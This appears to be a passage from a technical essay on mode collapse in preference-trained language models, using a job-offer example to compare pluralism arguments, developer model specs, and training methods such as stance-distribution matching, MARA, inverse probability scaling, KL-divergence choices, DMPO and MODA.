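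One objection is that some views should be rare, such as the popular misconceptions that preference training is partly meant to remove. Sorensen and colleagues accept that distributional pluralism would reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and they suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. The objection is a good reason not to copy public opinion on every question, but it doesn't justify removing the advice to stay, which is reasonable by nearly any standard.

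Another objection is that random answers treat users unequally. Two women with the same job offer and the same worries could get opposite advice because of a computer's random numbers. Matching the population doesn't even give more people the advice they prefer. If the chatbot always advises going, 60% of users get their preferred advice. If it advises going 60% of the time at random, the figure is

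$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$$

The minority's chance of getting its preferred advice rises from 0% to 40%, while the majority's falls from 100% to 60%. A chatbot that sets out both options, or asks the woman what matters to her, would serve both groups better. Random variation makes more sense when the aim is to represent a population. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know how many customers would choose each.

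Defenders of a single default can also argue that it makes the developer accountable. If a developer states how its model will answer, people can criticise the rule and check whether the model follows it, which is much harder with a model that answers differently each time. Anthropic gives a similar reason for publishing the document that guides its chatbot Claude, saying that it lets people tell which behaviours are intended.

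This argument supports a default that someone has chosen and published. The shift from 60/40 to 98/2 instead results from a penalty weight and a group of annotators, and the developer may not know it has happened. The minority's complaint is therefore strongest when the default is an accident of training and users can't override it, and much weaker when the developer has stated the default and the model readily argues for the other side on request.

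### What developers say about contested questions

In their published rules, two leading developers mostly aim for a restrained default combined with steerability. OpenAI's rules for its models are in its Model Spec. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two of its default rules: to assume an objective point of view, and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both are at the "user level", so a user can change them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds that when the company customises or localises its own products, it should never override a rule above the lowest level, "guidelines", except to comply with the law. Outside developers who build on OpenAI's models don't have to follow this principle.

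According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic similarly instructs Claude not to offer political opinions unasked, to avoid persuasive rhetoric and to use neutral terms. When a user asks for an opposing view, Claude should be able to state it so well that its supporters would accept the statement as their own, a standard called the "Ideological Turing Test". In late 2025, Anthropic tested the even-handedness of five models, which all now have successors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

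These rules suit questions that people already recognise as politically divisive. They are less helpful for the job offer, because few people would consider it political and a user usually wants advice rather than a neutral survey of opinion. A model could follow all the rules and still advise nearly everyone to accept the offer.

Written rules also leave room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Anthropic tested twelve models from four companies on value conflicts that such rules don't settle, such as whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Three AI judges agreed only moderately on whether the replies complied with a set of rules, because they understood the same wording differently. OpenAI has since published its own tests of how well its models follow the Model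 Spec, described in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). Accountability also has gaps because *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it.

### Setting the mix deliberately

Developers could also decide how often each view should appear and train the model accordingly. Dierking and colleagues propose a method for this called stance-distribution matching. The developer sets a target $q$, such as 60% of replies in favour of going and 40% in favour of staying. Training then maximises the usual objective with one more penalty:

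$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p_\pi$ is the share of the policy's replies that express each view, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly training holds those shares to the target. (Dierking and colleagues write both weights as their inverses.) The new penalty applies to views rather than individual replies, so it avoids the problem that one view can have more possible wordings than another.

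They prove that the penalty changes only how often each view appears. Among replies that advise staying, the best policy has the same preferences as ordinary RLHF, so it still favours the clearer and more helpful ones. The shares of the views end up between those of ordinary RLHF and the target:

$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\beta}$$

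where $s$ is a view. With no extra penalty, $\alpha$ is 0 and the result is ordinary RLHF. As $\kappa$ grows, $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the shares approach the target. The table applies this to annotators who prefer going by 60 to 40, an even reference policy and a 60/40 target. Each pair gives the percentage of replies in favour of going and staying.

| Weight on the target | β = 0.1 | β close to 0 |
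|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 (ordinary RLHF) | 98 / 2 | 100 / 0 |
| κ = 0.1 | 90 / 10 | 99 / 1 |
| κ = 1 | 68 / 32 | 69 / 31 |

With a fixed κ, no view included in the target disappears completely, however strongly training optimises the reward. But a small κ does little to preserve a view, since one with a 1% share is practically absent by default. Even at κ = 1, the mix is more lopsided than the target, because the annotators' preference counts in both the target and the reward.

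One AI judge identifies prompts that raise the issue, and another rates where each reply falls on a scale between the two sides. Rating enough replies to every prompt would be expensive, so Dierking and colleagues compare the combined ratings from all relevant prompts with the target. They argue that matching the target across prompts is also the more natural goal, since few people want a chatbot to give a different opinion each time they repeat a question.

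However, the combined total can hide collapse on individual questions. A chatbot could meet a 50/50 target for independence and family duty by always telling people to take distant jobs and always telling them to spend holidays with their parents. It would never advise the woman to stay. The robot that always goes left from position A and right from position B has the same problem.

The preliminary test used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and free-text questions about everyday decisions. In each of two settings, Dierking and colleagues rewarded one side of a cultural value and set a target mix for a different value. The model's default shifted to the rewarded side, while its mix on the other value moved closer to the target. This shows that the two goals can coexist when they concern different values. The test did not cover cases where the reward and the target directly conflict,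 such as when annotators favour going and the target protects staying.

The method leaves the choice of target to the developer. A survey could supply a target, but it would depend on whom the developer surveyed. If 60% of people in one country and 30% in another favoured going, a target of 45% would match neither. When OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review model behaviour, about a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI did not adopt every change their preferences suggested.

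Even a perfect survey would not settle whether a view held by 5% of people should get 5% of the answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues face the same choice between their two scores, one of which weights every view equally while the other weights each view by its number of supporters. Equal shares would give a tiny group as much space as a large majority, and the result would depend on how finely someone divides the views. With proportional shares, a small group's view would rarely appear by default, so its members would depend on the chatbot to present their view alongside others or argue for it when they ask.

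## Training methods that keep several modes

Stance-distribution matching requires a developer to name the contested views and choose a share for each. Most other methods need less guidance from the developer. They change the reward, the penalty for moving away from an earlier policy, the policy's input, or the training data. They define a mode differently, so a method can increase variety by its own measure and still lose a legitimate answer, such as the advice to stay near one's parents.

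### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues adjust rewards so that the optimal policy makes all good responses equally likely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the earlier condition for two responses to be equally likely. Let $z$ be a good response that is common under the reference policy, and $y$ a good response that is rare. To meet the condition, the training program replaces the rare response's reward with

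$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

In each batch, the training program finds all responses with a reward of at least $\tau$, the threshold for counting as good. Among these, it chooses the response most probable under the reference policy as $z$ and gives the others the adjusted reward. Responses below the threshold keep their ordinary reward.

The robot in the earlier example turns the block clockwise in 45% of runs and anticlockwise in 5%, and fails in the rest. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, strong optimisation led to a 90/10 split. At β = 0.1, MARA raises the reward for anticlockwise to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. The best policy then uses each direction half the time and fails about once in 40,000 runs. At β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.022 produces the same even split.

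The threshold determines which alternatives count as legitimate. Every response above it gets a reward based on that of $z$, so differences in reward among those responses no longer matter. This suits tasks with checkable answers. For chat, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, which ranks responses against each other rather than testing whether each is acceptable. If replies in favour of staying score slightly lower than replies in favour of going, they could all fall below the threshold, and the method would not help preserve them.

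Like preference matching, MARA works on individual responses rather than views. If there is one acceptable way to advise the woman to go and ten acceptable ways to advise her to stay, its ideal policy advises staying 91% of the time.

In the experiment that asked a language model to pick 1 or 2 at random, many runs with MARA ended with a nearly even split, while ordinary training had nearly always collapsed to a single answer. The gains in chat were smaller. After ordinary training with a method called RLOO, ten answers to a prompt included an average of 3.88 meaningfully different ones. With MARA, the average was 4.14 under a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward one. Only the second gain is hard to explain by chance, and another measure of variety in meaning hardly changed. The reward used in training fell slightly, from 15.56 with RLOO to 15.42 and 15.33 with the two MARA versions,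 but a separate reward model scored both higher than RLOO.

A drug discovery test shows that more answers don't always mean more kinds of answer. A model wrote molecules as text, and a program scored how well they should bind to a target and how easily chemists could make them. In one task, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally different groups among them fell from 67 to 59. In a second task, the number of groups barely changed, from 35 to 36.

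### Dividing the reward by popularity

Sinha and colleagues change the reward to cancel the factor $p_i$, the outcome's own probability, which gives common outcomes larger updates. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, replaces the reward $r_i$ with $r_i/p_i$. The average reward becomes $\sum_k p_k(r_k/p_k)=\sum_k r_k$, so each outcome's adjustable number $z_i$ now changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i}-\sum_k r_k\right)=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

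The probabilities stop changing when $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 end up with 53% and 47% of the runs, whereas ordinary training with a weak KL penalty would nearly eliminate the second.

In practice, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group of responses to the same prompt.
2. Sort them by outcome and calculate each outcome's share of the group.
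3. Divide each response's reward by its outcome's share, or by a set minimum if the share is smaller than that.
4. Update the policy with GRPO, a common method that compares each response's reward with the group's average.

Suppose 12 of 16 successful runs go clockwise and 4 go anticlockwise, each with a reward of 1. Ordinary GRPO makes no change, because every reward equals the average. If each reward is first divided by the share of runs that went the same way, a clockwise run gets 1/0.75 = 1.33 and an anticlockwise run gets 1/0.25 = 4. The average is then 2, so the update makes anticlockwise turns more likely and clockwise turns less likely.

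Sinha and colleagues first tried this on a grid. A policy starts in one corner and at each step either moves one square along an axis or stops, and the reward depends on where it stops. On a two-dimensional grid, four regions have equally high rewards. GRPO converged on one of them, as did FlowRL, a method meant to match probabilities to rewards. The scaled version reached all four.

They also tested language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid answers, and ran the same type of molecule test as GX-Chen and colleagues. The table compares the scaled method with GRPO, except in the molecule test, where the comparison is with REINVENT, a standard method for designing molecules.

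| Test | Measure | Standard method | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 2 dimensions | Distance from the ideal probabilities | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Grid, 4 dimensions | Distance from the ideal probabilities | 0.00052 | 0.00037 |
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | Valid answers found | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | Valid answers found | 32% | 90% |
| Logical programs | Valid answers found | 10% | 61% |
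| Molecules, SYNTH task | Distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| Molecules, SYNTH task | Distinct molecules scoring above 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| Molecules, ALL-AMIDE task | Distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |

The puzzles are the best evidence here that a method can keep legitimate alternatives, because every answer counted is valid and different from the rest. But they measure coverage, not how often a single answer is valid. The molecule results show more high-scoring molecules, but not whether there were more kinds of them. The size of these gains can't be compared with MARA's either, because REINVENT found 5,433 molecules on the ALL-AMIDE task in GX-Chen and colleagues' test and only 1 in this test.

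Someone has to define what counts as the same outcome. A program can do this for puzzles and destinations, but a chatbot rarely words its advice the same way twice. If each of 16 replies counts as its own outcome, every share is 1/16 and every reward grows by the same factor, which does nothing to correct the balance between going and staying. Here too, the developer would have to group replies by view. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* describes one possible method, Darling, which learns to distinguish differences in meaning from differences in wording and combines this signal with a reward for quality.

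Rewards fitted to human comparisons raise another problem, because inverse probability scaling depends on the ratio of two rewards, while the Bradley-Terry formula determines only their difference. If 60% of annotators prefer going to staying, the difference is 0.405. Rewards of 0.405 for going and 0 for staying would eliminate the advice to stay, whereas 10.405 and 10 would produce a 51/49 split, though both pairs fit the annotators' choices equally well. Using $e^r$ as the reward would solve this, since the odds of going would be 1.5 to 1 whatever constant is added to both rewards. Sinha and colleagues did not test the method on human preferences.

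Their estimates of popularity are also noisy. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, groups of 4 responses recovered 18% of valid answers and groups of 16 recovered 33% to 44%, depending on the minimum chosen. Groups of 32 did worse than the best groups of 16. Variety can still disappear within each outcome. On the earlier grid with two destinations, the policy kept visiting both but used only a few of the paths to each.

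### Penalties that cover more modes

Some researchers keep the reward the same and change the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Choice of Divergence* for language models trained on problems with checkable answers. They first sampled eight answers to each training problem from the starting model and put the problems it nearly always solved in a "mastered" set. On the remaining problems, they trained the model to maximise reward with no penalty. On the mastered ones, they trained it only to stay close to the correct answers it had already given, using either forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each policy with the average of the two.

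Minimising forward KL amounts to imitating stored answers, so it is a form of rehearsal. Nobody has to list the modes, but training can preserve only those in the stored answers. The main forward KL version stored one answer per problem, which can't represent two methods of solving it. A later version stored all eight answers to problems that the model had solved on all eight attempts. Even then, a method used 10% of the time would be missing from the stored answers to a given problem 43% of the time.

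In the main test, Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, was trained to write database queries. Bird's problems are the most like the training data, and Spider's are of a different type. Each cell shows accuracy on a single answer, then the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16. The last column averages results over six sets of mathematics problems, with 8 to 64 tries each, after training only on queries.

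| Training | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4%, 75.0% | 71.0%, 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5%, 67.7% | 73.0%, 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0%, 71.8% | 71.0%, 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL on mastered problems | 60.4%, 71.6% | 77.4%, 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon on mastered problems | 62.8%, 72.4% | 76.0%, 84.1% | 60.2% |
| Jensen-Shannon on all problems | 57.4%, 76.6% | 71.8%, 90.3% | not reported |

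On Bird, forward and reverse KL did about equally well. The advantage of rehearsal appeared on Spider and in mathematics, where it kept the model from forgetting what it could already do. Solving one problem in several ways is a different ability, and getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is only indirect evidence of it. Li, Zhou and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They report that a model trained with forward KL solved problems in several styles, while one trained with reverse KL used a single style.

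Applying the penalty everywhere (last row) gave the highest coverage of any trained model, but accuracy on a single Bird answer fell below that of GRPO without a penalty. The results also depended on the penalty's weight. The Jensen-Shannon result in the fifth row used a weight of 0.2. At 0.01, the weight used for reverse KL, the Jensen-Shannon model solved only 68.1% of Bird problems within 16 tries, fewer than the reverse KL model.

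Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, compare the policy with a target based on rewards instead of with the starting model. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), draws a group of $G$ answers and gives answer $i$ a target share $p_i$ proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$. It then adds a penalty to the GRPO objective:

$$\frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(p_i-q_i)^2$$

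$q_i$ is the policy's own share for answer $i$ within the group, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. At $\alpha=1$, near the values that worked best, two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 have target shares of 52% and 48%. But with rewards of 1 and 0, the failed answer still has a target share of 27%. The penalty doesn't separate legitimate alternatives from mistakes, so the GRPO part has to remove the mistakes.

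The shares $q_i$ are computed from each answer's average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. This makes them a poor guide to how often the policy gives each answer. If two 400-token answers differ by 0.1 in this average, their shares are 52% and 48%, but the first is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as the second. *Beyond Mode Collapse* concludes that with a large enough $\lambda$ the policy samples answers in proportion to $e^{r/\alpha}$, but this doesn't follow when the shares are computed from per-token averages.

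DMPO produces better answers than GRPO. On hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, the researchers scored each answer against a good reference solution. DMPO averaged 43.9% and GRPO 40.1% when the problems were in text, and 43.1% and 38.4% when they were in pictures. Mathematics accuracy rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. However, these scores measure the quality of single answers, not the number of distinct solutions, and the DMPO policy had lower entropy than the GRPO policy during training. The gains are consistent with a policy that searches longer before it settles on one method.

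A result from training for helpfulness seems to conflict with this. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two penalties, one for moving away from the starting model and one for moving too far in a single update. When they changed the second penalty from reverse to forward KL, training became more stable, but the final reward was lower in a comparison over three runs. They think forward KL made the model explore too little to find better responses.

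This penalty compared the new policy with the previous round's policy, not with the starting model. Once training settles, the two policies are the same, so in theory the penalty disappears and doesn't affect the final optimum. It can slow training, which would explain a lower reward after a fixed amount of training. The experiment didn't measure diversity, and a penalty that follows the policy as it changes wouldn't protect the starting model's modes.

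According to the theory, a forward KL penalty toward the starting model also lowers the average reward, because it keeps less rewarded modes. Applying the penalty to mastered problems avoids most of this loss of reward, since the stored answers to them are already correct. Applying it to every conversation would also make a chatbot rehearse its popular misconceptions. The choice of what to rehearse therefore matters more than the direction of the KL.

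### Giving each way of answering a number

A policy doesn't need to be multimodal for every input if the input can change. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes MODA, a method that adds a number to the prompt and trains one language model to respond differently to different numbers. If $z$ is one of $m$ equally likely numbers, the model's overall policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac1m\sum_{z=1}^{m}\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

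The overall policy can give several answers even if each of the policies on the right concentrates on one. For example, if two of four numbers lead to advice to stay and the other two to advice to go, picking a number at random gives each piece of advice half the time. A user who wants another answer could also change the number, if the developer lets her.

Longhini and colleagues used codes in a similar way to keep several robot routes. MODA adds a quality threshold, and the model earns a reward for diversity only when its response passes it. The threshold depends on the prompt and on how well a frozen copy of the reference policy does. Without this threshold, the model could earn the reward by switching languages, padding its replies or going off topic.

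MODA increased an embedding-based measure of diversity by 29.1% and general ability by 22.4% compared with the base model, so both can improve together. These figures don't measure any loss in general ability relative to ordinary preference training, which might have raised it further.

Nobody has to specify the modes, so the numbers could stand for going and staying, or for four ways of telling the woman to go. As with the robot's codes, users can't tell what a number does until someone tries it, and the same number might produce blunt advice in one conversation and cautious advice in another. Labels such as "the case for staying" would be more useful for contested questions, but someone would have to write them and check that the model follows them.

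### Choosing more varied data

Developers can also preserve variety by changing which examples the model learns from. One example, cited by GX-Chen and colleagues, is diverse preference optimisation (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025). For each prompt, this method draws a pool of replies, scores their quality and measures how unusual each one is. It then pairs an unusual high-quality reply, marked as chosen, with a common low-quality reply, marked as rejected. Training proceeds as in DPO.

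Under ordinary selection, if replies that advise going score slightly higher, they become the chosen replies, and good replies that advise staying may become the rejected ones. Drawing the chosen and rejected replies from separate quality groups avoids this as long as replies giving both kinds of advice pass the quality threshold. If staying is the less common advice, a good reply in favour of it may be chosen. But what counts as a mode depends on how rarity is measured. If rarity is measured by vocabulary, an oddly worded reply in favour of going could be chosen instead. The method also sets no target for how often each kind of reply should appear, so enough training on rare replies could make them the new default.

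The comparable choice for imitation is to use more varied teachers. The Olmo 3 results suggest that this could help, but the versions that Karouzos and colleagues compared differed in more than their number of teachers. Ten teachers that all learned from the same model might add little variety. The developer has to check that the teachers supply different views and that those views are reasonable.

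### Alternatives the reward doesn't recognise

Most of these methods keep an alternative only if it receives a high reward. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared methods that maximise reward with methods that match a wider distribution, and applied both to moral reasoning. Reward maximisation worked at least as well, even though moral questions often allow several reasonable answers. High-scoring responses to the moral questions were more alike in meaning than those to mathematics problems.

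This is a good reason not to assume that a more complicated method will improve moral reasoning scores. It is weaker evidence that moral questions have few legitimate answers, because the reward determines which answers score highly. If a scoring rule favours going, the high-scoring answers will cluster around going, and MARA or inverse probability scaling will do little to preserve answers that favour staying. The developer would have to correct the reward first, as Chen and colleagues tried to do for image styles.

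### Modes missing from the starting policy

Methods that learn from the policy's own responses can't restore a mode that the starting policy lacks unless training happens to find it. MARA's ideal policy gives a good response the same probability as other good responses, even if the reference policy produces it only once in a million samples. But training can't raise the reward of a response that is never sampled, and it would take about three million samples to have a 95% chance of drawing this one. Inverse probability scaling has the same limit, since an outcome with no responses in the group has no reward to divide. Rehearsal can only repeat what the starting model produced. MODA's diversity reward encourages exploration, which may uncover something new, but it doesn't identify which alternative is missing.

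A rare mode is easier to save than one that never appears. On average, the Push-T policies that Zhang and colleagues trained on mirrored demonstrations took their less favoured direction in 2.4% of runs. At that rate, a group of 16 runs would miss the direction 68% of the time, but if only one run took it and succeeded, inverse probability scaling would multiply that run's reward by 16 (or by 10, if the minimum probability were set to 0.1). Eight of the ten policies never took the second direction in 50 runs. For those, it would probably be quicker to repeat the imitation stage on the demonstrations, which contain both directions, using a method that keeps both.
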